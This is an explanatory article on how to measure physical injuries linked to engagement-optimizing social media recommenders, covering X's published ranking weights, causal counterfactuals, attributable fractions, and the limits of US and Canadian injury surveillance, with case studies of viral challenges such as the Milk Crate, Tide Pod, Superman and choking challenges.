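# Measuring physical harm caused by engagement-optimizing recommendation systems

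## How a feed that rewards attention could injure someone

A recommender is the system that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user of a social media service sees. Most large services train theirs on their users' behaviour, and engineers set each one to increase a measurable quantity, called the engagement objective, such as predicted watch time, likes, comments or shares. Some people have hurt themselves, or died, after copying, filming or dwelling on what such a feed showed them, and families, regulators and researchers have asked how much the ranking is to blame.

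When a fourteen-year-old breaks an arm copying a stunt from a video, blame is hard to assign because several events led to the injury. Someone filmed the stunt, a company hosted the video, a ranking rule put it in the teenager's feed, and the teenager decided to try it. If any one of these had not happened, the arm might not have been broken. Working out what the ranking rule contributed requires first knowing what the rule is.

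### What the ranking formula adds up

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Its default feed, For You, is therefore the best example of a working ranking formula, though other services' formulas will have different terms and weights.

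The documentation that X (2026) published with its code in May describes what happens when a user opens the app. The system gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a model finds similar to what the user has engaged with before. It throws out duplicates, stale posts and blocked authors. A transformer (the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots) then takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, linger on it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

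score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The system then makes a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by strangers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August 2026 code, reports that the system scores a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 and shows 35.

X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. The table shows the main ones, as listed by Antipov (2026) in a Russian trade press article, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The figure for viewing time comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

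| What the model predicts the viewer will do | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Repost it | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote it, or send it by direct message | 5 each |
| Copy the link to pass it on | 20 |
| Look at it, per predicted second | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

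As Antipov explains, each of these weights multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will take an action, such as reporting or liking the post. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to count at all. A rumor soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), but that misreads the weights as applying to actual reports and likes.

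Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the model predicts a 5% chance that a viewer will like a baking video, a 0.4% chance of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.002% of a report. On those four terms, the video scores 0.025 + 0.020 + 0.020 − 0.005, or about 0.06. A stunt video has a lower chance of a like (4%) but higher chances of a reply (1%), a copied link (0.4%) and a report (0.003%). It scores 0.020 + 0.050 + 0.080 − 0.007, or about 0.14, so it ranks above the baking video.

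Suppose that one viewer in a hundred thousand tries the stunt and breaks an arm. The injury doesn't change the sum. X's May documentation lists fifteen predicted actions, all of them things a viewer does inside the app. Injury is not on the list and could hardly be, since it happens outside the app and the system records taps and viewing time.

The nearest thing to a penalty for danger is the weight on reports and mutes, but a viewer who enjoys a stunt has little reason to report it. After the ranking, X also runs a separate filter that drops posts with labels such as spam, violence or gore, whatever their score. A cheerful video of a dangerous act can still get through if neither a person nor a classifier has labelled it. The filter also applies fewer checks to posts from authors the viewer follows. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that following someone removes.

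Viewing time is also an awkward signal because it counts a second of horrified staring the same as a second of pleasure. Its weight is small for now, since 125 predicted seconds add as much as one like predicted with certainty. But Elon Musk, X's owner, has outlined new models that better predict how long people will look at a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

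Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the predictions from the weights. A prediction, such as whether someone will reply, can be right or wrong. The weight given to a reply is "a judgment made by the platform", and the company can change it easily.

X changes the weights it gives to different actions. A reply had a weight of 13.5 in 2023 and 5 in August 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted such frequent changes after the first release. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each new version, found that a like had risen to 0.708 and "not interested" had moved to −55.72 by a release after 24 November 2026. Anyone investigating an injury would need the weights used in the days before it.

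They would also need some assurance that the public code was the code in use, which outsiders cannot get from the code alone. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 release back from the user's screen and found 13 places where the live system depended on models, services, lists or settings that the company had left out. The August 2026 release is much more complete, but Mick still found one ranking switch whose setting the public code does not show.

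### Routes from the feed to the body

A formula that takes no account of injury might still do no harm. For the ranking to matter, there has to be some path from an ordered list of posts to a damaged body, and there are at least six:

- Copying a stunt: a boy tries at home a dangerous act that he has seen strangers perform for applause.
- Taking risks to make content: a hiker steps over a barrier at a cliff edge to get a better shot.
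- Learning a dangerous skill: a teenager picks up from a clip how to steal a car, and crashes it.
- Distraction at the wheel: a driver glances down at the next video and misses a red light.
- Repeated exposure to self-harm material: a girl in distress watches one such post to the end and gets dozens more over the following weeks.
- Incitement to violence: a false rumour about a stranger fills a town's feeds, and a crowd attacks him.

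Challenges, in which people film a stunt and invite others to copy it, have attracted most of the press coverage, but they are not clearly the largest source of injury. Any video that distracts a driver can lead to injury, so a recommender that got better at holding attention could cause crashes even if it showed only cooking clips.

The ranking also plays a different part in each case. In the self-harm case it acts directly on the victim. The model uses the girl's viewing history to predict what she will look at next, so one long look at a post can lead to another like it. The hiker at the cliff may have seen no cliff videos, but she was motivated by the prospect of an audience, and the ranking determines who gets one. The man the crowd attacked may not even have an account. When one person's exposure harms someone who saw nothing, the effect is called a spillover, and a study that compares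 injuries among heavy and light users will miss it.

### Four questions that sound like one

Exposure and amplification need to be defined before anyone can ask what the ranking did. Exposure is what a given user was shown and how often. An investigator can't tell from a video's fifty million views whether one injured boy saw it once, forty times or never. Amplification is the extra exposure an item gets under one ranking rule compared with a stated alternative. The term has no definite meaning without that alternative, because the same post can get more exposure from For You than from a chronological feed, but less than from a list of the week's most-liked posts.

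The question "Did the algorithm cause this?" can mean any of four different questions. Each has its own counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one specified thing had been different.

1. Would the injury have happened without the content? Imagine that nobody ever made the video.
2. Would it have happened without the platform? The app is gone, though the video may be on another one.
3. Would it have happened without personalised ranking? The app and the video are still there, but everyone sees posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.
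4. Would it have happened with personalised ranking under another objective? The recommender still tailors each feed, but it sorts by a different score.

Only the fourth question concerns the engagement objective. People still confuse the questions, usually by showing that a video led to an injury and concluding that the engagement objective caused it. Suppose a boy is hurt attempting a stunt after his best friend filmed it and sent him the video. He would have been safe without the video, so the answer to the first question is no. But he would have seen it under any ranking, so the engagement objective contributed nothing to his injury.

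The third and fourth questions are the easiest to confuse, since both concern ranking. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their values and then compared each user's For You feed with the feed of accounts they followed. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to appear in For You. The study properly measures amplification against a stated alternative. But the two feeds differ in where they find posts as well as in how they score them, so the comparison addresses the third question, not the fourth. It doesn't show whether a tailored feed with a different objective would also have favored those posts.

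Testing the fourth requires changing the score while holding everything else fixed. Li and Gao did this in simulation. They rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election and ran it under several scoring rules. They studied misinformation, so the result is not evidence about injuries. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low-credibility and other posts, and sometimes widened it. The gap did narrow under a rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes, regardless of likes. The effect of the engagement objective therefore depends on what replaces it, and a comparison with "another objective" is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

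In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that people outside the company can now run the ranker. Re-scoring a set of posts under new weights would show which ones rise and fall, but not what users would have watched next or what creators would have filmed if the ranker had rewarded something different.

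### The attributable fraction

Each of the four questions also applies to a whole population, where it becomes a question of what share of all injuries would not have happened under the counterfactual. Epidemiologists call this share the attributable fraction.

attributable fraction = (observed cases − counterfactual cases) / observed cases

Suppose hospitals treat 100 children for injuries from a stunt. In this invented example, they would have treated 10 if nobody had made the videos, 30 without the platform, 60 without personalised ranking, and 90 if the ranking had used a particular alternative objective. The fractions attributable to the videos, the platform, personalised ranking and the objective are then 90%, 70%, 40% and 10%. They add up to more than 100% because one injury can need several causes, and removing any of them would prevent it. Nobody can therefore find the objective's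 share by subtracting the other shares from the whole. The objective's share can also be negative, if the alternative would have hurt more people.

Researchers seldom observe the counterfactual cases. What they can sometimes estimate is how many people were exposed and how much more often those people came to harm. The population form of the fraction uses these two numbers:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

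Here p is the share of the population exposed, and RR is the relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among the rest. Suppose p = 0.2 and RR = 1.5 in a city of a million people, where the unexposed have a risk of 100 injuries per million. The 800,000 unexposed people suffer 80 injuries. The 200,000 exposed people suffer 30, but would have suffered 20 at the unexposed rate. The total is therefore 110 injuries instead of 100, and the extra 10 are about 9% of the 110. The formula gives the same result, 0.1 / 1.1.

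A relative risk of 1.5 would be a serious finding for the people exposed, since the exposure would account for a third of their injuries (10 of 30). Across the city, it would account for one injury in eleven, or about 9%, and the rest would have no connection to the feed. If the exposure is having seen the stunt video at all, the 9% answers the first of the four questions. A different objective would presumably still have shown the video to some of those 200,000 people, in which case optimizing for engagement accounts for only part of the 9%. The size of that part depends on the amplification, so the full calculation must include both.

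The formula also assumes that the exposure caused the extra risk, which is an unusually weak assumption for recommenders. A recommender shows stunt videos to the people it predicts will be interested, who are probably also the people most likely to try a stunt anyway. Suppose a video causes no injuries, but thrill-seekers have three times the risk of everyone else and make up 40% of viewers and only 10% of non-viewers. If everyone else's risk is 1, the average risk is 1.8 among viewers and 1.2 among non-viewers. The relative risk is then 1.5, the same figure as before, even though the video had no effect.

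## What hospital, poison-centre and death records can show

Every version of the attributable fraction starts from a count of injuries. In the United States, that count usually comes from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects records from a sample of hospital emergency departments. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, runs NEISS to identify products that injure people. It was not designed to identify harmful videos, so researchers who use it for that purpose are limited to what a nurse happened to write down.

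### From one visit to a national estimate

CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* explains how injuries are recorded. When a patient arrives with an injury, staff ask how it happened and enter the answer in the medical record. At the end of each day, a coordinator reads the department's records, selects the injuries that involve consumer products and codes each one from a list of hundreds of products and activities. The coordinator also records details including the patient's age, diagnosis and injured body part, and writes a line or two about the incident, known as the narrative. The product code doesn't imply blame, so the skateboard count can include a child who tripped over a skateboard as well as one who fell off.

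For most of the past three decades, about 100 of more than 5,000 hospitals took part. CPSC draws them at random from five groups, four defined by emergency department size and one made up of children's hospitals. Each record has a weight, roughly the number of visits nationwide that it represents, and adding up the weights gives a national estimate.

CPSC also provides a margin of error, based on the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard error divided by the estimate:

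95% confidence interval = estimate ± 1.96 × estimate × CV

An estimate of 100,000 with a coefficient of variation (CV) of 9% has a 95% confidence interval from 82,360 to 117,640. CPSC considers an estimate unstable if it is below 1,200, rests on fewer than 20 records or has a CV above 33%. Its online query tool does not return unstable estimates.

A viral stunt can easily produce too few NEISS records for a reliable national estimate. About one hospital in fifty takes part, though these hospitals handle a slightly larger share of visits. In CPSC's *NEISS Data Highlights* for 2024, 891 records represent 34,538 martial arts injuries, and 2,398 records represent 97,511 injuries from a group of ball games, so each record represents about 40 visits. If a stunt sent 200 people to emergency departments across the country, NEISS would collect about five records. Ordinary chance variation could make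 that number anything from two to nine, giving national estimates from 80 to 360.

CPSC would call all of those estimates unstable. Reaching its minimum of 1,200 takes about 30 records whose narratives make clear that the stunt was involved. If only a quarter of the narratives do so, nearly 5,000 people would have to go to hospital because of the stunt before a researcher could produce a stable estimate.

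### Poison centres, Canadian hospitals and death certificates

US poison centres pool their call records in the National Poison Data System, which covers every centre in the country and so avoids NEISS's sampling problem. It updates almost in real time. Staff record the product, the patient's age, the outcome and whether the contact was intentional. Product codes can identify a brand. Vohra (2018), in *Exposures to Single Use Detergent Sacs Reported*, extracted Californian cases using separate codes for Tide Pods, Gain Flings and other detergent packets.

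The weakness of poison-centre records is that people choose whether to call. Kendric and Durrani (2026), in *Trends in pediatric household cleaning product exposures*, note that most reports come from the callers themselves, that nobody can verify them independently and that there is no population denominator, so the calls cannot give a rate of injury. In these records, "exposure" means any reported contact with a substance, whether or not it caused harm, and does not refer to content seen in a feed.

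The Canadian Hospitals Injury Reporting and Prevention Program (CHIRPP) collects records from 11 children's hospitals and 9 general ones. Patients or their carers fill in a form about how the injury happened, which gives researchers a more direct account than a coordinator's summary. But the hospitals are not a random sample. Zutrauen, Cheesman and McFaull (2024), in *Pediatric injuries and poisonings associated with detergent packets*, explain that CHIRPP cannot give national incidence and that it under-represents rural people, Indigenous people and deaths. They report their results as a share of all CHIRPP cases, which can rise only because other injuries have fallen.

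Death certificates cover nearly everyone who dies, but they contain little information about why a person did something dangerous. Officials classify each death with a code from the International Classification of Diseases, and for poisonings the code identifies a group of substances. In a report on child poisonings, CPSC (2024) counted 59 deaths in 2022 under X42 (narcotics and similar drugs) and 19 under X44 (other and unspecified drugs). If a teenager died after taking too much of an ordinary medicine for a video, officials would record the death under a drug code, and they would record a choking death under suffocation whether or not a dare led to it.

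To learn more, researchers have to ask people who knew the person who died. *Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide* drew on interviews with relatives and friends, and found that five of the young people had taken part in online challenges, three of which involved physical harm. Taking part in a challenge doesn't prove that it was connected to the death, but a cause-of-death code would not show that the person had taken part in one.

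### No field for social media

*Head, face, and neck injury patterns across the life course* (Alfertshofer, Hoch and colleagues, 2026) lists what a NEISS record contains: the date, the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, the body part and diagnosis, where the injury happened, how the visit ended, up to three products, a narrative, and indicators for fire, alcohol and drugs. No indicator shows whether the patient was copying or filming a video. CPSC could add one, as it did for alcohol and drugs in 2019. The standard poison-centre variables and death codes don't record this either. Zutrauen and colleagues had to search CHIRPP's narratives for a viral trend.

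CPSC suggests searching the narratives for things that have no code. But a search for "TikTok" finds a case only if the patient mentions TikTok, a member of staff writes it down, and the coordinator thinks it worth copying. Alfertshofer and colleagues report a median narrative length of only 83 characters, which is about fifteen words.

The search would miss a boy who hides the cause of his injury by telling the nurse he tripped, an entry that says "internet challenge" without naming an app, and a hiker whose entry says only that she fell while taking a photo. It would also return irrelevant cases, such as someone who dropped a phone on her face while watching TikTok in bed.

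A rise in mentions from year to year could reflect more injuries, more users or longer narratives. In January 2019, CPSC raised the limit on narratives from 142 characters to 400, just as TikTok was becoming popular in the United States.

Even a perfect narrative would not show how a patient came across the content, because nurses don't record whether a recommender showed him a stunt or a friend sent it. Hospital records can therefore help answer whether an injury would have happened without the content, but not whether optimizing for engagement contributed to it.

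### Milk crates

In August 2021 a Facebook post set off the Milk Crate Challenge, in which people filmed themselves climbing over pyramids of stacked milk crates, which tended to collapse. Similar videos had existed since at least 2011, but the stunt had not been a craze. NEISS has no product code for milk crates, so for *Social Media in Real Life*, Forrester searched the narratives from 2000 to 2021 for the letter groups "mil" and "crat" and read every matching record. The main analysis covered 174 records of leg and foot injuries, representing an estimated 8,107 emergency visits over the 22 years (confidence interval 5,832 to 10,381).

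Hardly any of these visits were related to the challenge. About 85% of the estimated injuries were to people aged 20 or over, and most involved a single crate that someone fell off, walked into or tripped over. Visits averaged 398 a year in 2006–2011 and 305 a year in 2017–2021, the period that includes the challenge.

Forrester then looked at milk-crate injuries to any part of the body in 2021 alone. Of 40 records, nine named the challenge and three more described something consistent with it. The twelve patients were aged 7 to 50, and eleven were male. Seven went to hospital in August, four had fractures, and hospitals admitted only one. Twelve records are too few for a national estimate under CPSC's rules, and Forrester gave none. If each record represents about 40 visits, the national total would be near 500, but chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 250 to 850.

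A search for the challenge's name would have missed three of the twelve records that Forrester identified. Some of the patients in the other 28 records may also have been attempting the challenge without anyone writing it down. Comparing 2021 with an ordinary year gives a rough check. Forrester's estimate for all body parts was 29,322 visits over 22 years, or about 1,330 a year, which corresponds to around 30 records. The year of the challenge therefore had about ten more records than usual, close to the twelve identified. This is mild evidence that few cases were missed, though a count that averages 30 will often vary by five or six by chance.

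Only two of the twelve patients injured a leg or foot, so just two of the 174 records behind the 8,107 figure involved the challenge. Those two would represent about 90 visits. Yet Omega Law, a firm that represents injured people, blames the challenge for 8,107 injuries treated in hospital in 2020 and 2021. The firm appears to have misread 2000 as 2020, and it has attributed two decades of household accidents to the challenge.

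### Detergent packets and the 35,000 visits

Omega Law attributes more than 35,000 emergency visits by people under 18 between 2016 and 2020 to the Tide Pod Challenge, in which teenagers filmed themselves biting into packets of laundry detergent. But small children also swallow these packets, mistaking them for sweets, so judging this claim requires knowing the patients' ages.

In Canada, Zutrauen and colleagues found 904 patients aged 17 or under who visited CHIRPP hospitals because of detergent packets between April 2011 and October 2023. The median age was two, and 86.5% were four or younger. Where the record gave the context, most had been playing. Of the 47 patients aged 10 to 17, 22 had swallowed a packet on purpose, all intending to harm themselves. The viral trend did not appear in any narrative.

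Those 22 patients show why researchers shouldn't treat every intentional poisoning as a dare. The trend's absence from CHIRPP is weaker evidence. Canada has about a ninth of the US population and only 20 hospitals take part, so a craze that hurt a few hundred Americans might not appear in CHIRPP's data.

In American records, too, most cases involve small children. Healio's *Children still exposed to laundry detergent pods at high rate* (2024) reports more than 114,000 calls to poison centres about laundry packets from 2014 to 2022. Zutrauen and colleagues give a similar count for children under six alone. A researcher quoted in HuffPost's *Laundry pods are still a bigger danger to kids than parents realize* said children under six made up 92% of recent cases.

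Kendric and Durrani counted 87,962 cases involving laundry products of all kinds from 2016 to 2023. Their data could not fully separate packets from other detergents, and they included only unintentional exposures among children under six, which excludes teenagers acting on a dare. Across all the household cleaning products they studied, 84.1% of the children were under three. Of the laundry cases with a known outcome, only 2.9% had moderate or more serious effects.

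Poison centres recorded a sharp rise among teenagers. *The Role of Primary Care Physicians in Curtailing Harmful Social Media Trends* (Gupta and Dhingra, 2018) reports 39 intentional cases among adolescents and older people in 2016 and 53 in 2017. In the first 15 days of 2018, there were 39 cases among 13- to 19-year-olds, 91% of them deliberate ingestions. The daily rate was about 18 times that of the previous year. This increase was far too large to be chance, and it coincided with a wave of videos.

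Some of the rise may have come from publicity. News coverage gave parents more reason to call, and teenagers who had never seen a video could hear of the challenge that way. Gupta and Dhingra also describe a scare over a different challenge, in which most of the videos discouraged the act and very few attempts were confirmed.

The poison-centre figures still give a sense of scale. Centres received reports of roughly 35 children under six a day, which would be about 500 over the same 15 days, compared with 39 teenagers. If all 39 had gone to hospital, NEISS would have recorded about one of them.

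NEISS estimates for the same years contradict the 35,000 claim. Zutrauen and colleagues cite 13,176 packet injuries from swallowing or to the mouth and airway, and 8,654 eye injuries, among people under 18 in 2016–2020. The total is about 21,800 for all ages under 18 and all circumstances. If those patients had the same age distribution as the Canadian ones, about 18,900 were four or younger and about 1,100 were aged 10 to 17. Even 1,100 is too high for the challenge, since about half of the Canadian patients in that age group were hurt when a packet broke or burst. Judging by the poison-centre counts, the challenge probably sent between a few dozen and a few hundred teenagers to American hospitals.

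The firm's number seems to have come from older data. NEISS estimates for 2012 to 2014 put injuries among people aged 18 and under at 9,814 from packets and 26,062 from other laundry detergent, a total of 35,876. Omega Law also writes that 71.3% of the Tide Pod patients had been poisoned and 72.2% had dermatitis. In the 2012–2014 data, those percentages describe two separate groups, with poisonings making up 71.3% of packet cases and contact dermatitis making up 72.2% of other detergent cases. If the firm used this data, most of its 35,000 patients were injured by other detergent rather than packets, and all of them went to hospital at least three years before the wave of videos in January 2018.

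In the same article, Omega Law adds up teenagers' emergency visits in 2022 for drug-related harm, fractures, concussions, burns and suffocation. It divides the total by the number of teenagers on Instagram or TikTok and reports that such harm affects about 1.3% of them. The firm concedes that the data do not necessarily establish a causal link. But it describes nearly 85,000 of the visits as "due to social media challenges gone wrong", which assumes an attributable fraction of 100%.

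### How much injury counts move anyway

Since narratives miss so many cases, a researcher might instead look for a rise in the kind of injury a stunt would cause. But injury counts also rise and fall for many other reasons. Alfertshofer and colleagues counted 2,345,287 NEISS records of injuries to the head, face and neck from 2006 to 2025. Head injuries rose by 83.4%, from 44,277 records a year to 81,223, while injuries to the face, eyes and mouth hardly changed.

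Alfertshofer and colleagues suggest that the rise could be due to an ageing population, greater awareness of brain injury, more frequent use of scans and more older people on blood thinners. Falls account for 53% of all the records, and people aged 65 or over make up the largest share of the head injuries. The growth of a social network over the same period would correlate with this rise even if the network had caused none of the injuries.

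The yearly counts also contain sudden jumps.

| Years compared | Head injury records, first year | Head injury records, second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 and 2009 | 48,325 | 60,033 | +24% |
| 2019 and 2020 | 63,352 | 53,489 | −16% |
| 2024 and 2025 | 68,789 | 81,223 | +18% |

The first jump came before Instagram or TikTok existed. If it had happened ten years later, people would probably have attributed it to an app. The fall in 2020 came with the pandemic, when people stayed at home and avoided hospitals. CPSC (2021) found that reported injuries of all kinds were 45% lower in April 2020 than in April 2019. A stunt that spread during the lockdowns could have injured thousands of people even as the totals fell.

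The latest jump probably reflects a change of hospitals. On 1 January 2025 CPSC switched fully to a new sample of 77 hospitals. Ten of the old hospitals were not selected for the new sample, and eight that were selected chose not to continue. In a statement to the White House budget office, CPSC acknowledged that changing the sample interferes with tracking trends, and said it had collected data from both samples throughout 2024 so that analysts could link them. Alfertshofer and colleagues counted raw records without weights, so a change of hospitals directly affects their totals. Head, face and neck injuries went from 34.2% to 34.8% of all NEISS records, which means that records of all other injuries combined rose by about 12% in the same year, an increase that head-first stunts would not explain.

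If a stunt sent 2,000 people to emergency departments with head injuries in one year, NEISS would collect about 50 records of it. The head injury series changes by at least 412 records from each year to the next, so the stunt would not stand out in it.

The teenage detergent cases stood out in January 2018 because the comparison covered only one product and only intentional cases, of which there had been about one a week. Among children under six, an extra 39 cases over the same 15 days would have raised calls about detergent packets by only about 7%, and calls about all cleaning products by about 1%. Anyone looking for the effects of a challenge in injury records therefore has to know in advance which product, age group and weeks to examine, and usually learns that from the videos or the news.

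### Surveillance in 2025 and 2026

CPSC planned the change of sample, but NEISS has also lost data for other reasons. Ordinary NEISS covers injuries that involve consumer products. In 2000 CPSC and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) extended it to all injuries, including those from motor vehicles, assaults and suicide attempts. According to *Modernization or Misstep* (Griffin, 2026), an article for the Consumer Federation of America, this All Injury Program shut down abruptly in 2025, amid layoffs and budget cuts at the CDC. The closure reduces the data available on four of the six routes from feed to physical harm: crashes in stolen cars, distracted driving, self-harm and mob violence.

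CPSC told the budget office that NEISS is the only national system that tracks product-related injuries treated in emergency departments. By July 2026 it was down to roughly 70 hospitals, with none in 14 states, according to the announcement of its replacement, NEISS-R (CPSC, 2026). The agency expects NEISS-R to be fully in effect by the beginning of 2027. Hospitals in all 50 states will send standardized electronic records instead of hand-coded ones, and CPSC says the new system will detect rare and fast-moving hazards much sooner. That would be useful for a craze that lasts three weeks, but the change will also break the data series again, two years after the last break.

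Griffin doubts that the agency is managing the change well. One in five career staff left CPSC in the first 16 months of President Trump's second term. Griffin cites a KFF Health News report that the agency had pressed hospitals to give a private contractor the names, addresses and diagnoses of all their emergency patients, and some hospital lawyers objected.

All twelve of Forrester's challenge cases were identified from written descriptions of the incidents, so the study of challenges depends heavily on whether those descriptions continue. CPSC has promised to collect only the minimum data it needs and to support the removal of identifying details before it receives the records, but it did not say in its announcement whether anyone will still write a description of each incident.

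## Case reports and surveys of dangerous challenges

Medical journals contain many accounts that tie an injury to a named challenge, because a doctor who thinks a case is worth publishing usually asks where the child got the idea for the stunt. These accounts include the patient's own story of how the injury happened. Hospital statistics lack that story, since a nurse filling in an emergency record has little reason to ask for it.

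*Risky social media challenges* (November 2025), by Leah Middelberg and colleagues at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, is a scoping review of work from 2000 to 2024. It maps the literature without pooling the results into one estimate. According to a secondhand summary, Academic Jobs' *Top 10 Social Media Challenges That Can Kill You*, the review covered 54 articles, of which 48 (89%) discussed injuries. Burns were the most common kind, and YouTube came up more often than TikTok (52% versus 32%). According to the hospital's own account for parents, *Risky Social Media Challenges* (2026), very little of the research dealt with preventing harm.

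Academic Jobs also gives figures of 33% for death, 29% for permanent harm and 67% for emergency care. These are shares of what has been published, so they don't measure the risk of taking part. Doctors publish deaths and unusual burns, but not minor incidents such as a boy choking briefly on a spoonful of cinnamon. The 89% figure is also affected by selection, because Middelberg and colleagues were looking for articles about risky challenges. Omega Law nevertheless treats the 89% as "clearly establishing widespread challenge-related harm".

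*Understanding youth participation in social media challenges* (Kobilke and Markiewitz, 2024) reviewed 66 papers from 2014 to 2023, including surveys, case reports, essays, a legal analysis and a guide. Most of the research was exploratory or concentrated on single cases, and little of it tested a theory. Some papers defined a challenge as a video competition with a hashtag, while others defined it as risky behaviour that people record and share. Only the first definition includes millions of harmless dances, so an injury rate per challenge would depend heavily on which definition a researcher chose.

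### What one patient's story can establish

*Severe pediatric burn injuries following a social media trend* (Bonner and Munro, 2026) describes a ten-year-old girl who burned her face after heating a toy in a microwave, as others had done online. *A New Spectrum of Self-Injuries* (Laghmiche, Dupire and Franck, 2024) describes two patients with skin injuries from challenges.

Reports like these can establish that content can lead to injury and, if the patient saw the videos before trying the act, the order of events. They are more convincing when the act is strange, because a child is unlikely to have thought of it independently. One good case is enough to disprove the claim that nobody copies these videos.

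A case report starts with someone who is already hurt, which epidemiologists call selecting on the outcome. It leaves out people who saw the video and ignored it, people who tried the stunt safely, and people who got hurt doing something similar without having seen any such video. Without those groups, researchers can't estimate the risk of injury for either exposed or unexposed people, so they can't calculate the relative risk needed for the attributable fraction.

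The fact that an injured teenager used a particular app is also weak evidence that the app contributed to the injury. *A content analysis of the Orbeez® Gel Blaster injury challenge on TikTok* reports that TikTok has 135 million American users, a quarter of them aged 10 to 19. That is about 34 million of the roughly 42 million Americans in that age group, so most injured teenagers would be TikTok users even if the app had no effect on injuries.

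### The Superman challenge

In the Superman challenge, friends throw someone horizontally through the air to film a flying pose, and are then supposed to catch them. *High-velocity trauma by social media* (Sennert, Schoof and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight children who came to one Hamburg hospital within ten days in December 2024 after taking part. Three were aged 12 and five were 14.

Three of the children had broken both wrists, and two had broken one forearm near the wrist. A sixth had re-broken an arm that surgeons had already repaired, bending the metal nails inside it. The other two had only bruises and scrapes. Sennert and colleagues write that all five children with fractures near the wrist needed surgery, but they count setting a bone without an incision as surgery. Three of the five needed pins or nails.

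The injuries fit the children's account, since someone who is thrown flat and not caught will probably land on both hands. Children rarely break both wrists at once, and those who do are mostly boys with mild fractures from ordinary falls. These three children had badly displaced fractures on one side, and two had also torn cartilage in the wrist.

The timing fits too, since serious injuries among children usually peak between March and October, when they are outdoors more, and these happened in December. Sennert and colleagues also cite news reports of the same stunt from Romania, the Balkans and Israel in 2024. A craze that spread only by word of mouth would be unlikely to appear in so many countries at about the same time, so the Hamburg children probably got the idea, directly or indirectly, from something online.

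The paper doesn't say how many such injuries the hospital treats in an ordinary December, which is needed to judge how surprising the cluster is. Suppose the hospital normally treats one child a month with two broken wrists. Three or more in ten days would then happen by chance about once in 200 such periods. If it normally treats four a month, that would happen by chance in about 15% of them. Sennert and colleagues say that the challenge led to a significant increase in injuries out of season, but this can't be established without the usual count. Because they selected children who said they had taken part, the dates show that the craze was brief in Hamburg, but not whether the hospital treated more fractures in total.

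They also note that five of the eight were girls, and suggest that fear of exclusion online may be narrowing the usual gap between boys and girls in risk-taking. If boys and girls were equally likely to be hurt, a group of eight would contain five or more girls 36% of the time. The number of girls may also reflect a preference among friends for throwing the lightest person.

The paper's discussion also repeats an earlier report that the Milk Crate Challenge nearly exhausted Baltimore's emergency services. This claim is more doubtful, because Forrester's hospital records indicate only about 500 emergency visits in the whole United States.

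The paper has no data on what the eight children had watched, because the researchers worked from medical records. Asking for the children's phones would have helped only partly, because the stunt needs several people and just one of them has to have seen the video to suggest it to the others. The child with the broken wrists may never have seen it, in which case her injury was a spillover harm. An investigator would also need the throwers' viewing histories and would need to know whether any of the eight were classmates, since one phone passed around a schoolyard could account for several patients.

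Even if all of those histories existed and each group contained one child to whom a recommender had shown the stunt, this would establish exposure but not amplification. Friends post their own attempts during a craze, and a chronological feed would show those too.

### Choking games before and after TikTok

Choking games, in which young people deliberately restrict their own oxygen to feel briefly lightheaded, have a long history, unlike the brief, new cluster in Hamburg. That history is a useful check on the tendency to blame whichever app is popular. The version that spread on TikTok from 2021 is known as the Blackout Challenge and is the subject of *Anderson v. TikTok*, a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl.

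The standard count of choking-game deaths comes from the CDC, which identified 82 probable deaths among people aged 6 to 19 between 1995 and 2007. Of those who died, 71 were boys, and the average age was 13.3. Death certificates don't single out choking games, so the CDC's researchers searched newspaper reports.

Most of the 82 deaths occurred after 2004. The Newtown Bee, a Connecticut newspaper, reported three or fewer a year through 2004, then 22 in 2005, 35 in 2006 and at least nine in 2007, which leaves no more than 16 for the first ten years. CDC's investigators did not know why the number had jumped. More children may have died, or reporters who had heard of the game may have begun to recognise it in deaths they would earlier have described as unexplained. YouTube launched in 2005, but the timing alone does not show that it contributed to the increase.

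Later counts are less careful:

| Source | Period | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 1995–2007 | 82 | Search of news reports |
| Advocacy groups | Each year | More than 100 | Groups' own estimate, including deaths they think officials misclassified as suicides |
| Local television | Two years, after the game resurfaced on TikTok | More than a dozen | Deaths "linked" to the challenge |
| Omega Law | Not stated | More than 100 | No source given |

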